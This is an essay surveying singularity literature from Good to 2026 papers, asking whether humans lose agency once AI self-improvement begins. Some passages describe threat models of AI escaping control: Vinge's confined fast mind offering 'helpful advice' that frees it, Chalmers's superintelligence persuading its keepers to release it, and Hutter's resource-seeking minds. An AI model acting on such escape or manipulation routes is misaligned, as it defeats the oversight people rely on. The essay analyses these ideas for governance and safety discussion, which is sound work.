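# Humans as passive observers in analyses of the technological singularity: the assumptions and their critics

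## The singularity argument and what a passive human role would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. In its best-known version, machines design better machines, which design better ones still, at a rising pace. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later made it famous under the name "singularity".

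In accounts of the singularity, people usually play a decisive part at the beginning because they build the first self-improving machines, but in many accounts they have no role afterwards. The passive-observer claim is that once self-improvement starts, nothing people do makes an important difference to its course or outcome. This is a denial of human agency, the ability of people, individually or through institutions, to change events by their choices. A reader can accept either this claim or the prediction of an intelligence explosion without accepting the other.

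### The argument in steps

Without its technical vocabulary, the argument for an intelligence explosion runs like this:

1. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. Because it is the better designer, it can design a machine that people could not have designed.
3. The new machine is a better designer again, so it can design a third, and the step repeats.
4. Each machine also works faster than its maker, so each step takes less time than the last.
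5. After enough steps there are machines far more capable than any person.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the singularity argument into numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He allows generous timescales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades.

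The explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++, which depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first machine scores 10% higher than its makers on some scale of intelligence, and each machine builds a successor that scores 10% higher than itself, the forty-ninth machine will score more than a hundred times as high as the first machine's makers.

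That arithmetic doesn't include how long each generation takes. The rising pace comes from a second argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. If the first design takes two years and each machine thinks twice as fast as its maker, the next design takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four. Together, the two arguments imply that an unlimited number of generations fits inside four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would end the sequence, but he sees little reason to think that human thought is anywhere near them.

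In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which a quantity goes to infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how one arises from a standard growth equation, dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is the capability of AI systems and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper then shows that this requires the generation time (the time taken by one design cycle) to shrink towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, capability remains finite at every date, however large the improvement in each cycle. According to the paper, nobody in the field appears to expect real capability to reach infinity; the equation is supposed to fit growth for a limited period and then fail.

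Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that keeps capable systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to build better ones. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a human decision to forbid the research. The most careful form of the argument therefore depends partly on human choice, and its premises leave open whether the condition will hold.

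Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow according to its length. How fast progress must be to count as an "explosion" is mostly a matter of convention; the research organisation Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, called any such threshold "ultimately fairly arbitrary". Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, with or without human help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly enough to cover a laboratory where people still do almost all of the work.

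*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the narrower term *autonomous* recursive self-improvement for the far end of that range, where AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and installing each improvement, with limited human direction. The paper adds that even then, anyone who uses the term has to specify how much people are involved and at which points.

### Making the claim precise

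Under the wide definition of recursive self-improvement, self-improvement has already started, and people still hire the researchers, buy the chips and decide which systems to release. The claim that humans become passive observers "after self-improvement starts" is therefore only worth discussing if it refers to a later point, something like the autonomous stage.

The passive-observer claim also does not cover the period before humans become passive. Chalmers discusses giving the first machines values that people endorse, in the hope that those machines will build successors with the same values. If that worked, people would have settled much of the outcome before becoming observers. Someone who believes the claim can therefore consistently think that what people do this year matters more than anything they have ever done.

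The claim also depends on what counts as "important". A regulator who delays a takeoff by a week has had an effect, but a defender of the claim can reply that the effect is unimportant. A delay of twenty years or a change in what the machines end up valuing would be harder to dismiss.

The passive-observer claim is related to technological determinism, the much older and more general view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Someone who holds that view about railways and telephones will probably also accept the passive-observer claim about AI. But someone could accept the claim about AI without being a determinist in general, if they think that people shaped every earlier technology and that self-improving machines will be the exception.

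### Five things people could be doing

"Passive" is too coarse a word for most purposes, because people can have at least five different roles in the process:

- *Doing the research*: having ideas, writing code, running experiments.
- *Choosing its goals*: deciding what the research is for and what the resulting systems should value.
- *Checking and approving results*: reading the output, testing the new system, signing off before anyone uses it.
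- *Stopping or regulating it*: refusing a licence, passing a law, cutting the power.
- *Living with the outcome*: working, voting and adapting in whatever world the process produces.

An observer in the full sense has only the last. To call people passive observers is therefore to claim that they lose the other four and that nothing they do to adapt makes an important difference.

People could lose some of these roles and keep others. In a hypothetical company, AI systems propose, run and grade every experiment, and no employee follows the details well enough to contribute an idea. The law requires a licence to start a large training run. The official who grants licences takes no part in the research and could not contribute to it, but she can still refuse a licence, and if the company obeys the law, it does not train the next system. Whether she would know when to refuse depends on checking,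 and whether her government would let her refuse may depend on what a rival country is doing. Conversely, a junior engineer at the same company some years earlier did research every day but could not have stopped any of it.

If a committee must approve each new generation and needs a month to do it, the generation time cannot fall below a month. The result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* then implies that the growth curve cannot become vertical. Growth might still be very fast, but one slow human step is enough to rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense, provided people actually keep that step in the process.

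Some recent work already treats the roles separately. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes one test for whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight, and another for whether audits, deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave, and incident reports still reliably reduce harm. Both tests could be positive at once, because a laboratory's AI systems could improve themselves without people while regulators could still reliably reduce harm.

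Alan Chan, Christoph Winter, Andrew Barto and colleagues make the same separation in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. They consider a world in which machines have taken over most AI research, and their proposals concern the roles left to humans: auditors who work inside the companies, a speed limit on capability growth, an option to shut down dangerous experiments, and emergency plans for the public.

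### Passivity assumed, derived and suggested

Writers arrive at a passive humanity in different ways, and the way determines what would count as an answer to them.

Sometimes it is a simplification. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a clean example. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

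Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β for ideas becoming harder to find. In the version for AI, A becomes the computational efficiency of AI systems, and the paper replaces L with C · A, the amount of computing power multiplied by that efficiency, so the equation no longer includes people. The paper lists restrictions that society might impose, including monthly speed limits, enforced pauses and outright bans, but sets such responses aside to study the growth curve, so the omission does not mean the author believes people will be helpless.

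*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* makes a similar assumption for a different purpose. It takes the automation of AI research as given, without arguing at length about when or whether it will happen, and tries to estimate how much output people would then have to supervise. Assuming that people no longer do the research lets the paper focus on their role in checking it.

In other analyses, human passivity is a conclusion. GovAI reasons roughly as follows. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. AI systems can run in many copies, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would help build better AI systems. Years of progress might then fit into months. Society might not adapt in that time, people might have little or no oversight of the research, and superintelligent systems might permanently escape human control. Because loss of control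 is the last step of an explicit argument, a reader who doubts it can examine the earlier steps. Chan and his colleagues also hedge this conclusion, treating loss of control as a risk that they want policymakers to reduce.

In 1951, Alan Turing inferred that people would lose control to machines from the difference in ability between them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes him as expecting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should "therefore" expect them, at some stage, to take control.

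Sometimes passivity is mostly a matter of tone. The opening sentence of IBM's *What is the technological singularity?*, an explainer for the general public, describes technological growth that becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible", and newcomers may well take this as a forecast of human helplessness before they meet any argument for it. Company heads who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun also made it sound like something that happens to people. Headlines can give the same impression of a careful paper. Olson (2026) kept the "may" when reporting the warning for the news site Axios in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, but later retellings could easily drop it.

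A definition of the singularity can settle whether people would control what follows before anyone has argued about it. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the singularity as the turn after which the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. This makes "people cannot control what follows a singularity" true by definition, and leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be a singularity in that sense. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, instead defines it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. His definition doesn't mention control. *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks such hypotheses into a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. People might steer that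 discontinuity or be left powerless by it. "Intelligence explosion" is therefore the safer term when human control is in dispute.

These distinctions matter because an objection to a simplification does not refute a conclusion. A critic might correctly point out that the growth equation above has no term for governments. This limits what anyone can forecast with the equation, which describes what would happen if governments did nothing. It does not affect GovAI's reasoning, which gives grounds for thinking that governments might act too late. To refute that reasoning, a critic would have to show that one of those grounds is mistaken. A complaint about the tone of an explainer affects neither the equation nor GovAI's reasoning. Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a model that leaves people out as evidence that people will not matter, when their absence is an assumption built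 into the model.

The case for human passivity rests mainly on five assumptions, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest. The first is that AI research stops needing human work, so progress no longer depends on how many people do it or how good they are. The second is that people are too slow to follow the process or to stop it. The third is that people's abilities stay as they are now while the machines improve. The fourth is that society does not react, or reacts only by adapting to what the technology brings. The charge of technological determinism applies to this assumption. The fifth is that competition between companies and between states removes the choice to stop, even for those who see the danger and have the means to act on it.

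## What the founding texts from 1965 to 2012 say people will do

Each of the five assumptions appears in some form in the founding texts on the singularity, published between 1965 and 2012. These texts also describe what people could do, sometimes within a sentence or two of the passages that make people sound helpless.

### Good and the last invention

Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by writing that people's survival depends on their building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He reasoned that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

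Many people quote only the first half of Good's sentence, as Chalmers did in 2010. The second half, which Vinge (1993) included in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, says the conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A Gizmodo article adds that writers who quote the passage almost always leave out the opening line about survival too.

Good says that people *need* not invent anything more, which excuses them from research but takes nothing else away from them. In his proviso, he also expects them to keep the machine under control, using the machine's own advice. This is somewhat circular, because a machine that honestly explains how to control it is already partly under control. If the machine is not docile, people need to invent at least one more thing, a means of controlling it, without the machine's help.

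Good had already considered the human role in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He expected people to hand over every problem of science and technology to machines and stop working. Whether utopia or extermination followed would "depend on how the problem is handled by the machines". Taken alone, this is very close to the passive-observer claim, but in the next sentence he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people, which somebody has to do beforehand.

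Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) gives the fullest picture of life after the explosion. He expected medicine to advance enormously from one month to the next, while human researchers "might have to take a back seat". Low-grade robots would take orders from people. The main machines would make political and economic suggestions, partly to deal with the unemployment and overpopulation that the machines had caused. Good joked that the suggestions would need to come in impressive-looking boxes, which makes sense only if people still decide whether to follow them. He wanted the world to have, eventually, a single machine controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict.

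In the same passage he imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding, without any human taking part in the decision, to join into one. He called this a possible route to world government. An editor of the volume expressed some doubt that humans would take a back seat. He suggested that in some very hard fields, such as psychical research, human scientists might keep an advantage because they can draw on experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

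By 1965 Good distinguished more clearly between the first ultraintelligent machine and later ones. He thought people would probably build the first in their own image, and ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones on principles he declined to guess.

### Vinge on inevitability and initial conditions

Vinge quoted Good's proviso and rejected it. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, followed by a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He thought the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. In that scenario, people start the process without choosing to, when they adjust a few parameters in a model whose predecessors had shown no sign of life and it wakes up.

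He argued that the singularity would inevitably happen if it was possible, but he took seriously the chance that it was not. A minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines had conjectured that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and the singularity might never come. In that case, engineers would fail to automate the design of better hardware, progress would level off, and the result would look like a golden age.

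Vinge thought, however, that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was technically possible. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that any country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. In this argument, people collectively bring about the singularity because they are competitive and the technology makes it possible.

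Vinge also argued against relying on confinement or built-in rules to keep a superhuman machine in check. On confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Over some years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set it free, and the masters would have only minutes to see through it. As for rules, Vinge thought that any strict enough to work would also make the machine less capable, so competition would favour the version without them.

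After arguing that people cannot prevent the Singularity, Vinge wrote, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and said people are free to set initial conditions that make the outcome less hostile to them than it might have been. He conceded that the right push may not be clear.

The two halves of the essay are consistent if the first is about whether a singularity happens and the second is about how it happens. On that reading, people lose the power to stop the process but keep some power over its direction, provided they use it early. But a skier can start an avalanche without knowing which village it will hit, so by the essay's own comparison, people's influence could be enormous and still be of little use to them.

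If competition favours the machine without rules, as Vinge argues, it should also favour whichever initial conditions give the quickest results, however dangerous they are. His preferred way of influencing those conditions, amplifying human intelligence with computers, partly avoids this problem because he believed it was also a much easier route to superhuman intelligence, but competition would still work against a safer path that was slower.

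### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In a note to his 2010 article, Chalmers credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with sorting writers on the singularity into three schools. Good belongs to the "intelligence explosion" school and Vinge to the "event horizon" school, whose main claim is that nobody can see past the event. The third is the "accelerating change" school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a wide audience.

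Kurzweil's argument rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that in any evolutionary process, biological or technological, each stage supplies better tools for producing the next, so change speeds up. When one technology approaches its limits, another takes over. His best-known example is a graph of how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy over the twentieth century. The curve rises through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He extended such trends to predict human-level AI around 2029 and a singularity in 2045.

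He also gives a simple mathematical version. Let V be the power of computers per unit of cost, W the world's knowledge of how to build them, and c₁ and c₂ constants. Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers add to knowledge faster:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, so knowledge grows exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, and multiplies the rate by that spending. The growth rate then rises exponentially, so knowledge grows doubly exponentially. The growth becomes very steep, but knowledge stays finite at every date, so this is not a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

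The equations have no term for researchers, voters or governments. They include spending, but as another curve rather than something people decide. Kurzweil compares this to a gas, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the pressure of the whole gas follows a simple law. In his comparison, individual inventors can choose whatever they like, and their choices average out.

Kurzweil still thought people should act. Much of the book deals with the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. He opposed giving up whole fields of research, which he thought would take a totalitarian government and drive the work underground, but he supported giving up particular dangerous capabilities and wanted heavy investment in defences. He was less hopeful about safeguards for AI, since he expected a greater intelligence to find a way round anything a lesser one devised. So in his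 account people can influence what the technology does and how well they are protected from it, but they have little influence over when it arrives. He expected them to merge with it once it had arrived, which would leave few unaided humans to be observers.

How much this limits human choice depends on whether the curves are law-like, and the evidence for that is disputed. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records Theodore Modis's criticism that Kurzweil's empirical case lacks scientific rigour. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Hutter warned readers about how the data for such plots are selected, a point he credited to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide to the date of human-level AI because he considered software the bigger obstacle. Even a perfect curve would be weak evidence that people could not have changed the trend,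 because almost nobody was trying to stop computers from getting cheaper during the century it covers.

### Chalmers and the condition in every premise

Chalmers wrote human choice into the argument itself. With its timescales and its condition included, the argument from human-level AI to AI+ (beyond the most intelligent human) and AI++ (far beyond that) goes:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
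2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

The condition comes from a distinction between having a capacity and using it. Chalmers assumes that people who can do something will do it if they have enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. If they don't, either the motivation or the circumstances must be lacking, so he divides defeaters into motivational and situational ones. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters are disinclination, where those who could build the next system don't want to, and active prevention, where somebody stops them by legal, financial or military means.

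Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly empty. For example, if nothing could be much more intelligent than a human being, that would make his premises false rather than count as a defeater. But a ban would be a defeater. If every government outlawed the research tomorrow and enforced the law forever, there would be no superintelligence, even though all his premises could still be true. Accepting his argument therefore does not commit anyone to a view on whether people could stop the process.

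Defeaters can arise at each of the three steps. People can decline to build AI, or build it and refuse to go further. Once AI+ exists, much depends on whether those systems are motivated to create successors, but an earlier human decision could still matter. Chalmers suggests building the first systems with a strong aversion to creating further ones, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to permit the next. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and says it is very far from foolproof. "Go slow" is one of seven maxims he offers in a note.

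Chalmers gives no figure for the probability of defeaters. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, but finds it "far from obvious" that there will be any. He considers active prevention entirely possible, though he doubts that it would necessarily succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not try prevention, because they thought holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

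Chalmers also considers that a believer in the singularity might reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater ones is enough to make the rest inevitable, whatever humans do. He grants that this may well be correct if such a system comes first. If it comes later, other AI+ systems, rather than humans, may be able to control it and so block the explosion.

People may have a more lasting influence through the values they give the first systems, if each generation passes those values on. Chalmers lists several ways this could fail. In an emergency, a system might have to create a powerful successor without time to get its values right. An enhancement might have unforeseen effects. Inherited values might also be lost if Kant was right that some values are more rational than others, because a sufficiently intelligent machine might then discard them as irrational. In that case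 human influence would end, though something better might replace it. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a system of any intelligence can have any values.

Chalmers is more pessimistic about checking AI systems. He recommends keeping early systems in virtual worlds where people can watch them. He thinks this could work for a while, but not for an AI++ (his term for a superintelligent system), which would understand human psychology well enough to persuade its keepers to release it. He sees four possible outcomes for people after that: extinction, isolation from the machines, life beside them as inferiors, or integration, which he prefers and in which people become superintelligent themselves. The passive observers in popular accounts belong to the second or third outcome.

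### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Hutter agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's article, but asked what an intelligence explosion would look like and to whom, which the article had left out. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, running on hardware that keeps improving. He calls the minds that take part "insiders" and ordinary humans at ordinary speed "outsiders". In his list of terms, he describes outsiders as people "watching a singularity", so they are observers by definition before the analysis starts.

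In Hutter's account, the human outsiders are useful at first because someone has to manufacture the computers, though factories already do this with machines. Then the insiders start to supply the blueprints for better computers and for better machines to make them. Humans think too slowly and too simply to contribute much to this, so their part shrinks. Soon, Hutter writes, they can only "passively observe some massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter".

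What happens to the outsiders next depends on the direction of the explosion. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into more and more efficient computers. For a time the outsiders can record what the insiders are doing and play it back in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Later their recording equipment can't keep up either, and they can measure only coarse properties, much as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas. The insiders may slow down to talk to them, but a biological brain can absorb only so much. In the end the insiders' world resembles a black hole seen from a safe distance, and the outsiders would no longer recognise it as a society.

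Hutter supports this with an argument from information theory. A society that depends on information has good reason to compress it, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. The more advanced the virtual society becomes, the more it might look like noise.

In an outward explosion, the computers take up more matter while their efficiency stays the same. The outsiders must compete with superior minds for resources, and Hutter thinks their only option is probably to flee. Eventually the computers spread too fast to escape, at up to the speed of light, and the outsiders die or become part of the virtual world. Humans can therefore watch the singularity for any length of time only if the explosion is inward.

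The insiders may not notice an explosion either. If extra computing power speeds up all of them and their surroundings equally, their lives feel the same as before, except that the outside world seems to slow down and finally stop. If the extra power goes into adding more inhabitants, no individual gets faster or cleverer. Hutter still distinguishes the insiders, who live through whatever changes their society undergoes, from the outsiders, who only watch.

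Hutter's prediction that outsiders would be bewildered depends on how close human intelligence is to its upper limit. He and Shane Legg had proposed a measure of intelligence that scores every agent between zero and one, with an idealised agent called AIXI scoring highest. No real computer can run AIXI, but machines could come ever closer to it. If humans were already near the top of the scale, the insiders would differ from them mainly in speed and in how much information they could handle. Outsiders could then record the virtual world, play it back slowly and understand it for as long as their technology lasted. Hutter doubts that humans are so near the top, but says he can't rule it out.

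In his 2012 reply, Chalmers was more optimistic about what each side would notice. He thought that even an inward explosion would probably affect the outside world, and that insiders would probably find some processes that had not sped up, which they could use for comparison. An outward explosion might begin with a short period of contact or with "sudden death". He agreed that outsiders would be unlikely to observe the whole process.

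Hutter's analysis applies only to a world in which nobody has stopped the explosion. Like Chalmers, he considers disinclination the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one, and he assumes for the rest of the paper that there are no defeaters. He gives reasons why outsiders could not follow an inward explosion or contribute to it, but no reason why they could not cut off its electricity. He did not need such a reason because his assumption had set active prevention aside.

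Hutter comes closer to denying human agency when he discusses goals. People could try out many different goals in the first machines, he writes, but would ultimately lose control as the machines built further machines. Competition would then favor minds that want computing resources. Those minds would acquire more resources and spread, other minds would die out, and before long nearly everyone in the virtual society would want resources, whatever its founders intended. If that is right, the influence of Vinge's initial conditions and Chalmers's inherited values would fade. Hutter allows for an exception in a world with a single mind or a very strict government, where there would be no competition to cause this selection.

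He writes that it is politically very difficult to resist technology and market forces, "but not impossible". He adds that a singularity may already be unavoidable in practice, like the fate of a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but whose engines are too weak. At the end of the paper, he asks how much freedom people have to shape the singularity and leaves the question open.

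### How the 2012 symposium divided

Hutter's paper was one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article in a journal symposium. By Chalmers's count, about four of them wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, including those by Hutter and Kurzweil. Another eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven thoroughly so. These groups add up to 25 and leave out the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness.

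These numbers are estimates of whether there will be a singularity, and are little help in judging whether people would matter during one. The sceptics whom Chalmers answers mostly argue that machines can't get that far. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. The philosopher Jesse Prinz came closest to relying on a defeater. He expected the process to be ended first by disease, environmental destruction, weapons, or whoever is running the simulation in which people may be living. None of the sceptics argued that people would consider a singularity and decide against it, although Chalmers had named motivation as the most likely obstacle.

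Contributors who took the singularity for granted said more about human action. Ben Goertzel proposed a way to delay it. Roman Yampolskiy analysed how to confine an AI system and thought that people should never release one, even if they had reason to believe it harmless. Chalmers answered that somebody would probably build an unconfined system eventually, so it would be better for the first one to be benign.

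The economist Robin Hanson saw the conflict between people and machines as an ordinary conflict between generations. An older generation can use contracts and payments to secure the loyalty of a younger one, and he expected the same methods to work with machines. On this view, people would still be parties to legal agreements long after machines had become more capable than them. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer, or that far more powerful systems would have much reason to respect human law. He cited what happened when invading societies met indigenous ones.

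He also replied to two commentators, McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought other subjects were more deserving of attention. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. Their thinking might not improve the outcome, but nobody could judge that without first thinking about the subject a good deal.

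### The texts compared

The table sets out what each author leaves to people in the five roles. "Before" and "after" refer to takeoff.

| Author | Doing the research | Choosing its goals | Checking and approving | Stopping or regulating | Living with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959–1965 | Before; a "back seat" after | Before, by giving machines the aim of serving people | After, by accepting or refusing the machines' suggestions | After, through the United Nations, if the machine is docile | Utopia or extermination |
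| Vinge, 1993 | Before | Before, through initial conditions | Fails against a much faster mind | None: rivals defeat any ban | Extinction, or a position like that of animals |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Before; merged with machines after | Before, within a trend that people don't control | No safeguard holds against a greater intelligence | Before, for particular dangerous capabilities | Merged with machines |
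| Chalmers, 2010 | Before | Before, with effects that may last | Before and during, for early systems only | Before, and perhaps between early generations | Extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration |
| Hutter, 2012 | Before; a shrinking part during | Before, but competition wears the goals away | During, with a growing lag, then none | Set aside by assumption | Watching an inward explosion or fleeing an outward one |

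Most of these writers can be read as limiting human agency to the period before takeoff, not denying it altogether. Vinge fits this reading best, because he gives up on preventing the event or keeping control after it but still thinks that early choices could make it less terrible. Kurzweil fits it with a reservation, since he lets people choose safeguards but gives them little influence over the timetable.

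Good and Chalmers both give people some agency during or after the takeoff, so reading their texts as treating humans as passive observers is too narrow. Good expects the United Nations to be in charge of a machine that has already overtaken every human scientist. Chalmers describes pauses between generations of machines, during which people inspect one system before allowing the next. These roles depend on conditions that may fail. Good's machine must be docile, and people must be able to keep Chalmers's first generation of machines from building its own successors.

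Hutter is the hardest to classify. His outsiders are closer to passive observers than anyone else in these texts, and his argument about competition casts doubt even on the choices people make beforehand. But his picture of the outsiders rests on his assumption that nobody would intervene, and he left open how much freedom people have. Readers who cite him for the view that people have none mistake that assumption for a conclusion.

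## Models in which human work drops out of AI research

Hutter said openly that he was setting human intervention aside. Formal models of an intelligence explosion often leave people out less explicitly, by starting from an equation with no term for human work. Whether that simplification is fair depends on how easily machines can replace human AI researchers, which economists have ways to estimate.

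### A growth equation without people

The usual starting point is the growth equation from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which other papers write with I for capability, a for the pace and p for the strength of the feedback:

dI/dt = a · I^p

Growth is exponential at p = 1, and at any p above 1 capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a formula for the latest that date can be:

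T = I₀^(1−p) / (a · (p − 1))

I₀ is the starting capability. If I₀ is 1, p is 2 and a is 0.5 per year, then T is two years. Capability doubles in the first year, again in the next six months, and again in the three months after that. If p were 1 instead, capability would reach only 2.7 times its starting level in two years.

Any influence people have in this equation is part of a, which covers everything that affects the pace except capability itself, including staff, chips, electricity and law. Treating a as a constant assumes that none of these change in response to what is happening. If regulators made laboratories halve a after six months, and again every six months after that, capability would level off at twice its starting value instead of reaching infinity, even though p would still be 2 and the feedback as strong as before.

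Jafari and colleagues bring people back into the model by adding a term for whatever the operators of AI systems do to limit growth, such as capping electric power, slowing the flow of data, or requiring a system to pass an evaluation before work continues. They prove that suitable limits would keep capability finite, but the proof gives no reason to expect that operators will impose them.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to the accelerating growth of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites this as a warning against extrapolation, since demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion. Growth slowed largely because people had smaller families, which the equation did not account for.

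### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), used a formula that does include people at the start:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. At first, human researchers supply nearly all the optimisation power. The system supplies more as it gets better at design, and Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which the system supplies most of the optimisation power.

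On the simplest reading, total optimisation power is the sum of what people and the system contribute. If the human contribution stays at 1, people do half the work at the crossover, when the system also contributes 1. They do 10% when the system contributes 9 and 1% when it contributes 99, even if they work as hard as ever.

Adding the contributions together assumes that machine effort can replace human effort of the same quality in every part of the research. If some part needs people, a system that contributes 99 times as much as they do won't produce 99 times as much progress. Even long after the crossover, the other 99% of the work could depend on the 1% that people do.

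After the crossover, when the system drives most of its own improvement, the speed of growth depends on recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. If the system's optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows only exponentially. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I as intelligence (I) rises. The growth rate is then proportional to the square of intelligence (p = 2), and in his example intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

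He supports the assumption with Moore's law, the observed doubling of computer hardware capacity every couple of years. If engineers achieved those doublings with roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier as the machines got better. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. He cites an economic study which found that a doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The trend offered as evidence that machines become easier to improve therefore depended on a large increase in human work.

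### What a small human share does to the pace

Suppose a research project would take people 100 days. If 10% of that time goes to work only people can do, and machines do the rest 100 times faster, the project needs 10 days of human work and 0.9 days of machine work, so it runs about 9 times faster. If only 1% of the work needs people, the project takes 1.99 days and runs about 50 times faster. With no human work, it takes one day and runs 100 times faster.

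In the first of these projects, the human work that once looked minor now takes up 92% of the time. Making the machines ten times faster again would only raise the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9. If people instead did their part twice as fast, the project would take 5.9 days, about 17 times faster than it did originally.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, made bottlenecks of this kind central to the debate about AI and growth. They argue that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back a whole economy, however productive everything else becomes. Thorstad applies their point to self-improving software, arguing that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster.

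The project above treats human work as impossible to replace. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe the cases in between. A common formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, combines human input H and machine input M. With equal weights, output is:

Y = (½ · H^ρ + ½ · M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution is σ. With one unit each of human and machine input, output is 1 for any value of σ. If machine input then rises to 100 while human input stays at 1, a σ of 0.5 makes ρ −1 and output 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. A σ of 2 makes ρ 0.5 and output (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

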